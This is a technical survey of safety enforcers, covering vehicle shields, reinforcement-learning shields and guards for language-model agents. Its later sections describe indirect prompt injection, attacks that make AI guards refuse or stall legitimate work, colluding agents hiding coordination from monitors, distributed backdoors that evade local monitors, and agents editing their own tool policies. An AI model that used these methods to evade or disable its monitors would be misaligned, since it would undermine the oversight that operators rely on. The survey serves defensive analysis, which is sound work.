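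This protection disappears if automated cars are easy to recognise. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who can tell automated cars from human-driven ones. In one equilibrium of the game, the cyclist gives way to human drivers 94% of the time and never to automated cars. Michieli and Badia expect automated cars to look quite different from current vehicles, and robotaxis with roof sensors already do.

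Fines could replace the risk of injury as a deterrent, but they work only if the police can identify enough of the offenders, as with people who block robotaxis. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen, China, tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers. Fines can't deter people who step out where they have the right of way, because those people aren't breaking the law.

People may be less courteous to machines than to other people. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer-controlled players, which found that people act more selfishly towards them and try to exploit them. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 participants, who treated a machine considerably better if they knew that a human would receive its earnings. Pedestrians may therefore be more courteous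 to a self-driving car with a visible passenger than to an empty one, although the experiment did not test road crossing. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that the tendency to exploit machines does not appear in every culture.

### Why a car should not fail to yield on purpose

In the pedestrian's calculation, a car could deter people by failing to yield slightly more than once in every 1,000 encounters. Camara and Fox analyse this idea with a model called Sequential Chicken. A car $y$ squares from the collision point and a pedestrian $x$ squares from it each choose, at every turn, to advance one square or two. The value of a position is the value of the game made up of the four positions that could follow:

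$$v_{y,x} = v\begin{pmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{pmatrix}$$

A program solves this by working backwards from the final positions, in which the two have collided or one has passed. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always a chance that neither will. A car that plays this strategy occasionally hits someone, but pedestrians sometimes let it pass, so it makes progress on a busy street where a car that always yields would make none.

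The threat works only if the car carries it out. If a fleet had a million such encounters a day, failed to yield in one of every 1,000, and 1% of pedestrians stepped out anyway, it would hit 10 people a day. Many of them would be children, people who hadn't seen the car, or visitors who didn't know how it behaves, and a threat can't deter any of them. The car would also break the rule that its enforcer exists to uphold. Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical and warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated murder.

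Camara and Fox look instead at milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or driving close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. These have to be used much more often to deter crossing. If a pedestrian loses 3 units from a scare, the expected gain from crossing is $1 - 4p$, so the car would have to scare more than one pedestrian in four. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether inflicting even small harms on the public is legal.

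Scaring people can also involve weakening the ordinary safety systems. In the trial by Soni and Fox, the software removed pedestrians from the images the vehicle used to detect obstacles, so that it wouldn't plan a route around them. This also hid them from the standard collision avoidance system. Soni and Fox called this a severe risk and relied on the operator's switch to prevent collisions.

### Opponents trained against one agent

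A computer program can search for an agent's weaknesses much more persistently than a pedestrian can. In machine learning, an "adversarial policy" is a policy trained to beat one particular agent through ordinary moves in a shared world. The victim's policy stays fixed during training, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of its environment and learn by standard reinforcement learning.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained attackers to beat simulated humanoid robots in two-player games. Some attackers won without playing well, by falling over or adopting strange postures that confused the victim's neural network. Victims that could not see the attacker's position resisted better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat a superhuman Go program in almost every game.

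A correct enforcer with accurate readings would prevent such an attacker from making the victim break a safety rule. But the attacker can still learn to cause overrides, and its reward determines which ones. An attacker rewarded for delay per second of effort will learn to wait until vehicle A is back at full speed, while one rewarded for a low average speed will learn to step in soon after A moves off.

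The network game by Hsain and Almuhammadi comes close to testing whether an attacker can learn to exploit predictable overrides. In the worst of their five networks, the trained attacker left fewer than a quarter of the hosts clean even though the safety rule held. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from predicting the defender's restrictions.

In the Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, a previously trained agent controlled the opposing snake. Their shield assumes that this opponent chooses its routes with fixed probabilities that depend only on its location. An opponent that learned to react to the shielded snake would violate this assumption and make the shield's risk estimates unreliable. Their paper leaves truly hostile behaviour out of scope.

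Their results do show how an opponent could benefit from a shield's caution. A snake can win by being the first to eat all its apples. A strict shield kept its snake away from apples whenever there was even a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. In the final tests, this was the only way a shielded snake lost. An opponent that learned to stay near the other snake's apples might win more often.

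A shield can assume the worst case instead of relying on fixed probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer computed such a shield for a grid world with an adversary that tries to catch the agent, and set the permitted risk to zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoid the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape effectively. However, the adversary followed a fixed patrol route, so it couldn't learn to exploit the shielded agent's caution.

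### What an override teaches the agent

Suppose a neural network drives vehicle A and learns by trial and error. Vehicle B is in the one-lane crossing, and A can propose to go or to wait. The reward is −1 for waiting and −100 for a collision. Without an enforcer, going causes a collision, so A learns to wait. With an enforcer, A waits whichever action it proposes, so both proposals earn −1 and A doesn't learn that going is dangerous.

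Many learning methods make an action more likely if it turned out better than average and less likely if it turned out worse. They change the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,(R - b),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of proposing action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed and $b$ is the average reward. In the example, $R$ and $b$ are both −1, so the policy doesn't change. Suppose A proposes each action half the time and the designers add a penalty of 5 for every override. Going now earns −6, waiting earns −1, and the average is −3.5. The difference $R - b$ is −2.5 for going and +2.5 for waiting, so A learns to wait.

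The effect of an override therefore depends on what the designers record for training.

| What the training uses | What happens to the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Proposed action with the replacement's reward | It gets credit for a safe result |
| Replacement action with its own reward | It gets no direct feedback |
| Proposed action with a penalty | It becomes less likely |
| Only permitted actions, offered in advance | The agent never tries it |

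Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacing actions after the agent has chosen them may bias what it learns. This can happen in the second row, for example, because the policy receives credit for an action it did not choose. Offering only permitted actions avoids the problem but requires a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list.

An agent may even get more reward by relying on its enforcer. Suppose B will stay in the crossing for two more steps, and each step of delay reduces A's reward by 1. If A proposes to go at every step, the enforcer blocks it twice and A enters on the third step. If A first checks that the crossing is empty, it enters on the fourth. Without a penalty for overrides, A will learn to propose going every time and rely on the enforcer to block it when going is unsafe. To remove this advantage, two overrides must reduce A's reward by more than one step of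 delay does, so the penalty for each override must exceed 0.5. An agent that has learned this habit would drive into B if an attacker disabled the enforcer.

### Removing the shield after training

Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence in Snake. They trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Two versions also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. A strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and a lenient one blocked any move with more than a 50% risk. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

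| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield removed, the agent trained under the strict shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield. Penalties accounted for less than half of this difference. With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance.

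Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalties worked poorly because they came too early. The shield penalised moves that might lead to a collision later, whereas an agent without a shield received its penalty when it crashed, which made the cause clearer. Penalties worked better for another agent, which avoided its opponent and concentrated on apples. With the strict shield, the penalties greatly reduced collisions after the shield was removed, but the agent trained without a shield still did best.

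These results come from a single video game. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compared training with and without a shield but did not test the shielded agents after removing it. In a grid world with slippery tiles, their unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but kept sliding into lava throughout training, which confirms that training alone can leave an agent unsafe.

### Why penalties can wear off

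An agent can also forget what a penalty has taught it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched for about four hours as an agent learned the Atari game Pong, and stopped its paddle from entering a forbidden zone. A neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt.

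The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agent mastered the game. But the agent still tried about once in 80 games. When Saunders and colleagues turned off further learning, the rate fell to about once in 330 games. When they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, it made no attempts.

The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the zone, it no longer received penalties, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned until it tried to enter again. Long after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that was penalized but not blocked never stopped entering the zone, although each penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a game. In another Atari game, an agent eventually found states that its learned blocker misjudged.

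### Training, testing and timing

The Snake results suggest training the agent in simulation without a shield and adding the shield at deployment. An agent trained this way won 913 games with the shield on, about as many as the other agents, and it did much better than them with the shield off. But this works only if crashes in training are harmless and the simulation is realistic. Saunders and colleagues note that accurately simulating people is infeasible for many tasks. If agents have to learn on a real machine, designers can keep the enforcer on during that training and also train the agents without it in simulation.

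The Pong results suggest stopping the agent from learning once it is deployed, although it then can't adapt to new conditions. If it has to keep learning, operators can track how often it proposes blocked actions, since an increase may mean that it is forgetting or that someone is provoking overrides.

Penalties carry a further risk for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because an attacker can trigger them. Suppose a delivery robot loses points for every override, and someone repeatedly causes overrides by stepping in front of it on one street. The robot may learn to avoid that street even when the attacker is absent. Designers could reduce this risk by penalising only overrides that the agent could have avoided, but they would need a reliable way to identify those overrides.

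Before an agent enters service, designers can train opponents against it. They should reward some opponents for breaking the safety rule and others for delaying the agent. They can also test the enforcer against a hostile version of the agent it supervises. Saunders and colleagues did this in Pong with an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped every attempt. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but an opponent that finds none may just not have trained long enough.

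Designers can also make overrides harder to predict without making them less safe. If a drone can safely avoid an obstacle on either side, it can choose at random, and an opponent that has to block one side in advance will guess wrong half the time. An enforcer that waits 3 seconds before returning control could wait a random time between 1 and 5 seconds, as long as it still checks that the way is clear. The average delay stays the same, but an attacker can't time the next trigger as precisely. Random choices help least near the edge of the recoverable set, where only one safe action may be left. They also don't stop a pedestrian who only needs the car to yield eventually.

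Unpredictable braking can frighten people even when the car is certain to stop. Camara and Fox give formulas for the distance a car needs to stop and the distance at which a pedestrian can still get out of its way:

$$d_{\text{crash}} = v t_c + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad d_{\text{escape}} = v t_p + \frac{w v}{v_p}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $w$ its width, $v_p$ the pedestrian's speed, $t_c$ and $t_p$ the two reaction times, $\mu$ the grip of the tyres and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A car 2 metres wide travelling at 5 metres per second can stop within 4.3 metres if its reaction time is half a second and the grip is 0.7. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and has the same reaction time can get clear only if the car is at least 9.6 metres away. Between these distances, the pedestrian's safety depends entirely on the car. Designers who want to vary the timing should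 therefore have the car start braking visibly at different points beyond 9.6 metres.

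## Enforcers among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, decides what to do next and acts by calling software tools, such as an email client or a payment service. Much of the text it reads comes from web pages, documents and messages written by third parties. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The agent's enforcer checks the text, the tool calls or both.

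Agents also pass on text from other sources. When agent A summarises a document for agent B, B's enforcer checks the summary but not the document, so the document's author can influence the enforcer indirectly. An attacker may only need to publish a web page, whereas the attackers in earlier sections had to drive into a vehicle's path or transmit on its frequency.

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) survey threats such as secret collusion between agents, attacks whose individual steps look harmless, and injected instructions that spread from agent to agent. They call the security of multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. The survey is partly a forecast, because it deliberately includes threats that few people have yet observed.

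*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories and scores 16 security frameworks against them. The best framework scored 65.3%, but according to the paper, no framework covers most of any category. These results are consistent only if 65.3% is a share of the maximum score. The list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of real attacks, because it comes from roughly 1,700 candidate threats that generative AI drafted and a certified professional reviewed.

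### Fixed policies over tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcer that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on the messaging service Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy permits the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and to send Slack messages to the user. No rule permits sending email, so the enforcer blocks the forwarding and returns an error message that explains the refusal. The agent then posts the summary.

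No single policy suits every task. Sending an email is right if the user asked the agent to update a colleague, but suspicious if the user asked only for a summary. A language model therefore writes a policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since the model reads untrusted text along the way, a fixed procedure checks its proposals. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ permits. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically if

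$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it permits nothing new. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, makes the comparison, so persuasive text can't influence the result. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement".

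On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did their legitimate tasks about as well with Progent as without it. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before seeing any untrusted text. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

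In the main tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Confinement gives no protection in that case. The 1.0% therefore reflects how good the model's policies were and provides little evidence about the value of the guarantee.

Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but a large group of agents could still produce many requests. At that rate, if five agents worked on each of 100 tasks a day and each made 20 updates per task, they would send 600 approval requests a day. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them without looking, and that an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. The approval screen may also show each agent's tools separately, so that nobody sees the whole chain of actions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the system automatically refuse a request if nobody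 answers it.

Shi and colleagues apply narrower policies automatically because removing permissions is safe, but removing one that the task needs can stall the agent. If injected text misled the model into doing this, the agent would need approval to get the permission back. An attacker who can't make the agent forward the inbox might still stop it from posting the summary.

A tool policy also can't detect harm that an agent causes through permitted calls. For example, an attacker's text might persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Progent doesn't check the agent's written answers, which may be false. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead to looser rules. Progent's solver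 detects when rules are loosened, but an approver can still accept the change.

### Guards that judge text

A learned guard is an enforcer that judges content with a trained model instead of fixed rules. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the RSFuzz team) distinguishes two kinds. A classifier scores text against a list of known harms. A reasoning guard is a language model that reads the user's task, the agent's history and the proposed action, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. According to the paper, reasoning guards have become the standard way for commercial coding agents to approve actions automatically.

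| | Fixed tool policy | Classifier | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool names and arguments | Text, against known kinds of harm | The task, the history and the proposed action |
| What it can't detect | Harm through permitted calls, false answers | New kinds of harm, harm spread over several steps | Harm that depends on facts outside its view |
| What can cause a stall | Missing permissions | Text that looks harmful | Text that looks harmful or takes long to analyse |

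A fixed policy always produces the same decision for the same call, and designers can prove what it permits. Nobody can prove what a learned guard will permit, and attackers sometimes get harmful content past one. But a learned guard can detect a dangerous action that no rule covers, so the two work best together.

### Making a guard refuse legitimate work

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that an attacker who can add a short text to another party's requests can make a learned guard wrongly refuse almost all of them. The added text doesn't have to contain a recognisable harmful request, and in some tests it was only about 30 characters long. Most other research on attacking learned guards looks at harmful content that they let through.

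The attacker needs a way to insert the text. Zhang and colleagues mention compromised client software, a template the victim downloads from a seemingly trustworthy source, and control of one agent in a group. If the text is in a template that the victim's software adds to every request, every later request fails after a single action by the attacker, so the harm keeps growing relative to the attacker's effort.

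The table shows the percentage of legitimate requests that each model refused. Llama Guard is a series of classifiers, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are general models that refuse unsafe requests themselves.

| Model | Attacker knows the model's parameters | Attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7 |
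| GPT-4o | – | 15.5 |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. Across all seven setups in which the attacker knew the parameters, the average share of refused requests rose from 75.5% for the first version to 93.2% for the third. The attack worked less well on long requests and transferred poorly to models of a different kind. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

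Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences. One makes random changes to each request before the guard reads it, and the other adds text designed to counteract an attack. Both reduced false refusals during an attack, but with either defence in place, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and refused more than 10% of harmless ones even when there was no attack. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were harmful, such a guard would miss more than 7 of them and refuse about 100 harmless requests.

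Inspecting what goes into refused requests is a better defence. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many refusals to check the software that assembles their requests, because removing the text the attacker added ends the attack. In multi-agent systems, often no person sees the refusals, so operators could record which documents and agents contributed to each refused request. If most refusals involve text from the same document, they can isolate that document without changing the guard.

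### Making a guard too slow to use

Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resisted their attack because it reasons better. But reasoning takes time, and the agent can't act until the guard has finished. Across eight models, Zhou and colleagues found that planted text could make a reasoning guard's analysis 13 to 63 times its normal length.

In a multi-agent system, the longest single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times longer than normal. On average, checks took 10.3 times as long as normal when the text was in a tool's output, 8.0 times as long when it was in a message from another agent, and 1.6 times as long when it was in the user's instructions.

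The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In one test, a supervisor gave tasks to four worker agents that shared a single guard, which handled one check at a time. When one worker encountered the text, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work. These agents affected one another only through the shared queue, so the cause differs from that of the chains of overrides in a line of cars.

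Planted text can also outlast the attack. In a shared code repository, it affects every agent that reads the file containing it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this could increase the time a coding agent spends on safety checks from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. The estimate appears to be calculated rather than measured, since it matches 15 actions of 9.2 seconds each, multiplied by the average growth in the length of the analysis.

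Designers who set a time limit as a remedy must decide whether the guard refuses or approves an action when a check doesn't finish. Zhou and colleagues tested both options with a 30-second limit on an agent that performed ten shopping tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, a guard that refused when checks timed out blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. With approval as the default, the agent completed six, but in one of them it submitted a payment after ten checks had timed out. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance. The 34 blocked actions and the unchecked payment are stronger evidence that both options can fail.

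Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting each action's limit in proportion to its risk and passing unanswered requests to someone else. An agent could proceed with a search when the guard is slow, but not with a payment. This reduces stalls, although an attacker can still hold up payments.

Other defences had mixed results. A filter for injected instructions rated the planted text as almost certainly harmless, because the text was fluent and resembled ordinary safety documentation. Zhou and colleagues also report that more capable guards can take even longer because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. One of their tests doesn't fit a simple link between slowdown and reasoning ability, because the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, by a factor of 27.6 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only 6.9.

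Training a guard to give short answers looks more promising. One guard in the study normally wrote about 170 tokens (pieces of words) per check, and planted text alone did not make it write much more. It became slow only when the researchers also forced it to continue past its usual stopping point, which an outsider who can only plant text couldn't do. However, a guard that gives short answers has less room to analyse a complicated case.

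Designers can also give each agent its own guard or a fixed share of the common one. This protects the other agents but not the one that read the text. A third option is to let fixed rules approve routine calls, such as reading a public calendar, so that the agent waits for the reasoning guard less often.

### Monitors that read only messages

Some designers propose supervising a group of agents by checking whether their messages agree. Al-Eryani proved that such a monitor has an attack budget of zero if every message it reads may be false. This result, his Proposition 3, applies to a monitor whose verdict depends only on the agents' messages and on models of how the agents behave.

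Suppose agent A orders goods, agent B pays for them, and the monitor has to make sure that B pays each invoice only once. An attacker who can influence both agents makes them report a single payment in either of two situations:

- B has paid once, and the reports are true.
- B has paid twice, and the reports are false.

The monitor receives the same messages in both situations, so it must either miss the second payment or stop honest agents too. This is the same problem as the earlier one with two disagreeing sensors, except that here the monitor detects no disagreement.

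Al-Eryani tested such a monitor on a simulated mobile network with five agents, each of which saw some of the network's measurements. The monitor gave each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, based on how well its report matched what the other agents expected. The attacker falsified measurements, and every agent honestly reported what it inferred from them. The network left its safe set at step 16 and eventually reached 35 times the limit, but no trust score fell below 0.48. When one agent gave a wrong report instead, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore detect an agent that disagreed with the others, but not when all the agents were wrong.

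The budget of zero depends on the assumption that an attacker can reach every agent. As with sensors, an honest majority could outvote the rest if the agents observed the same fact independently. Language-model agents are often not independent, because several may run on the same model or read the same document. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that colluding agents can also hide their coordination in messages that look ordinary, so even a monitor that reads every message may not find it.

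A log adds independent information if the tool writes it and the agents can't change it. In the example, the bank's record shows whether B has paid once or twice, whatever the agents report. A log that an agent writes about itself is no more independent than its other messages. Even a tool's log doesn't verify the text that the tool passes on. It can prove that an agent opened a web page, but not that the page is true.

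Al-Eryani's rule for trusted sensors shows how much logging is enough. If every message may be false, the trusted channels alone must determine the safety-relevant quantity. The bank's record is enough for the rule "pay each invoice once", but "pay only for goods that have arrived" also needs a delivery record that the agents can't alter. Al-Eryani studied mobile networks, so applying the rule to tool logs is an inference, but the central argument only requires that two different situations produce the same messages.

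### When every local check passes

Even monitors with accurate logs can miss a violation if each one watches a single agent. For example, a company may limit payments to a supplier to $1,000 a day and let agents A and B both make them. Each monitor tracks only its own agent's payments and blocks any that would bring that agent's daily total above $1,000. If A and B each pay $600, both monitors approve, but the total is $1,200. A better monitor for A would not help if it still tracked only A's payments, because its input would be the same whether B had paid $600 or nothing.

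The designers could limit each agent to $500 a day. This keeps the total within its limit, but it also blocks a $600 payment by A on a day when B pays nothing. Distributed Simplex has the same drawback when it splits a constraint between two neighbours. A shared record of the day's payments avoids the problem, because a fixed rule can then check the total before each payment.

In a distributed backdoor, an attacker splits harmful content into pieces that look harmless, and the harm appears only when an agent puts them together. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, examined when a monitor can still detect such an attack. They compared several kinds of monitor on the same pieces and found that a stronger local classifier did not help and that detection improved only when they changed what the monitor observed.

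Callahan (2026), in *Local Monitors Are Provably Blind to Multi-Agent Attacks*, a news report on the study, describes the main proof. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the pieces can be told apart from ordinary traffic in a monitor's local view. For any monitor with that view,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{ordinary traffic}) \le \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the monitor raises a false alarm for 1% of ordinary messages, it can detect at most 3% of the pieces. The headline's "provably blind" is too strong, because the proof applies only to pieces that look almost the same as ordinary traffic. If an attacker can't disguise a piece that well, $\varepsilon$ is larger and a local monitor may detect it.

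Showing the monitor more text isn't always enough either. Hu and Wang found that monitors with access to the full record of a run still missed the attack unless they could reconstruct the form in which the harm was visible. Callahan reports that a monitor trained on harmless traffic scored 0.874 on assembled code and 0.406 on harm composed in ordinary language. The score is the probability that the monitor rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless example, so guessing would score 0.5. Both figures come from Callahan's news report, so they deserve less confidence than the study's general finding.

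A monitor that examines the assembled result also has to serve several agents at once, so one slow check can delay the others. The payment record largely avoids this because it stores numbers and applies a fixed rule, leaving no text for an attacker to exploit. Designers can use such records for any rule they can express in terms of logged tool calls. When the harm lies in the meaning of the text, they still need a guard that reads it, and an attacker can try to make that guard refuse or delay every agent's work.

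## Securing the enforcer's own code and configuration

Every defence described so far relies on the enforcer running the code and using the settings its designers intended. An attacker who can change either doesn't need to block the machine's path, falsify its readings or learn how it behaves. Designers can accidentally do the same damage by installing a faulty update.

### Anderson's three requirements

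The usual standard for a trustworthy checker comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which a panel of experts prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so the panel had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile. It recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

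1. It always runs, whatever the program is trying to do.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For vehicle A at the one-lane crossing, the first requirement means that every command to the motor or brakes must pass through the shield, including commands from a remote operator or a mechanic's laptop. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism. If A's parking assistant can drive the motor directly, the designers have to protect and analyse it as carefully as the shield. The second requirement means that the neural network driving A can't write to the shield's memory or replace its files. The third is easier to meet if the shield looks up permitted actions in a table than if it shares a large program with the route planner.

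Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer that failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check switched off when acting on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into the system.

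The study also warns against relying on such testers. The owner can fix any flaw they find, but the system may still be insecure if they find none, because the result depends on their skill. The panel also expected little from adding security to a finished system. Both warnings apply to an enforcer that engineers attach to an existing machine, which may have paths to its motor that nobody has listed.

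### Everything that has to be correct

A reference monitor can meet all three requirements and still enforce the wrong rule, so the trusted computing base includes more than the checking code. The table lists what A's shield depends on.

| Part | What has to be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | It covers the whole crossing | The vehicles collide at the edge |
| Environment model | A can brake as hard as the model assumes | A stops beyond the line |
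| State estimator | It reports the true positions and speeds | The shield reacts to a false situation |
| Checking code | It applies the rule correctly | The shield permits a dangerous command |
| Clock | Checks happen on time | A travels further than the margin allows |
| Actuator path | Only approved commands reach the motor and brakes | A moves without permission |
| Update channel | It delivers only the intended code and settings | An attacker replaces any of the parts above |
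| Keys | Only the designers can sign updates | A forged update looks genuine |

Vehicle A's trusted base grows when A relies on a promise by vehicle B, because A's safety then also depends on B's shield, update channel and manufacturer's keys. Anderson's panel noticed the same problem in military networks. Each computer accepted messages on the "questionable" assumption that the sender was secure, so a hostile user who controlled one computer might compromise them all. Designing A's shield for B's worst-case behavior keeps B's software out of A's trusted base but causes more stalls.

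### Gaps between the check and the brakes

Even correct checking code doesn't help if a command can reach the motor without being checked. Designers often include such paths so that mechanics can test the motor or remote operators can move a stranded vehicle. An attacker who gains access to one can drive A into the crossing even though the shield is working correctly. Designers can prevent this by wiring the motor to accept commands only from the shield, but then mechanics can't move the vehicle unless the shield is working.

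The machine sometimes carries out a different action from the one the shield checked. Suppose the agent requests a speed of 10, which the shield interprets as kilometres per hour and the motor controller as metres per second. The shield calculates that A will need less than a metre to stop, but A will need 10. An attacker can look for commands that two programs interpret differently. Human approval has a similar weakness. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a company's live database. The person approves the request based on its label, and the system then changes the database. The remedy is to check, display and execute the same command in the same form.

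Conditions can also change after the check. An empty crossing may no longer be empty when A acts on its permission to enter. Even a short delay can use up the safety margin, as the formula for A's trigger distance shows:

$$D = vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

Here $v$ is A's speed, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $b$ its braking deceleration and $T$ the longest time between a check and the moment the brakes respond. With $v = 10$, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $T = 0.5$, the distance is 17.35 metres, as in the original example. If an attacker floods A's internal network and delays the braking command by 0.4 seconds, $T$ becomes 0.9 and A needs 23.7 metres. A shield that still triggers at 17.35 metres could let A cross the line at about 8 metres per second.

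Designers can make each permission expire after a short time and have A's brakes engage automatically if no new permission arrives. An attacker who delays messages can then stall A but can't use an old permission to send A into the crossing.

A corrupted settings file can cause the same failures without any change to the code. The table shows what happens if someone changes only A's braking value in the file, while the real brakes still deliver 5 metres per second squared.

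| Braking in the settings file (m/s²) | Trigger distance (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.75 | Override comes far too early |
| 5 | 17.35 | A stops at the line |
| 10 | 11.3 | A crosses the line at about 7.8 m/s |

Settings therefore need the same protection as code. This applies to language-model agents too, because an agent allowed to edit files may be able to edit the policy for its own tool calls.

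Finally, an enforcer needs power over the machine it protects, and an intruder who controls the enforcer gains that power. If A's shield can send any command to the motor, the intruder can drive A into B. If it can only apply the brakes, the intruder can strand A or leave it unprotected, but can't make it accelerate. Restricting the shield's commands limits this harm, but also rules out manoeuvres such as swerving.

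### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers took control of safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These computers act as enforcers by shutting down an industrial process if it becomes dangerous. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's networks to the controllers and installed malware called Triton. It altered the controllers' software in working memory and was designed to give the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

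The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that an employee of the institute and his co-conspirators wanted the safety system to work unsafely while appearing normal. Prosecutors say the malware instead caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. The accused is presumed innocent.

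The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes the security company FireEye, which found that the controllers shut down after a built-in check comparing the code in their redundant processors failed. The explanations are compatible because a bug in the malware could have caused the failed check. The check therefore worked, but this is weak evidence that it would stop a similar attack, because better-written malware might have passed it.

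Disabling a safety controller doesn't damage a plant that is running normally. CISA explains in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that an attacker could harm people by disrupting the process and the safety system at the same time. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed a second tool to disrupt the process, but nobody had found one. It is therefore uncertain how close the plant came to a disaster.

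The attack shows that putting an enforcer on its own computer isn't enough to protect it. Engineers could reprogram the safety controllers over a network, so an intruder who reached a computer on that network could reprogram them too. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, addressed the vulnerability in 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used older versions.

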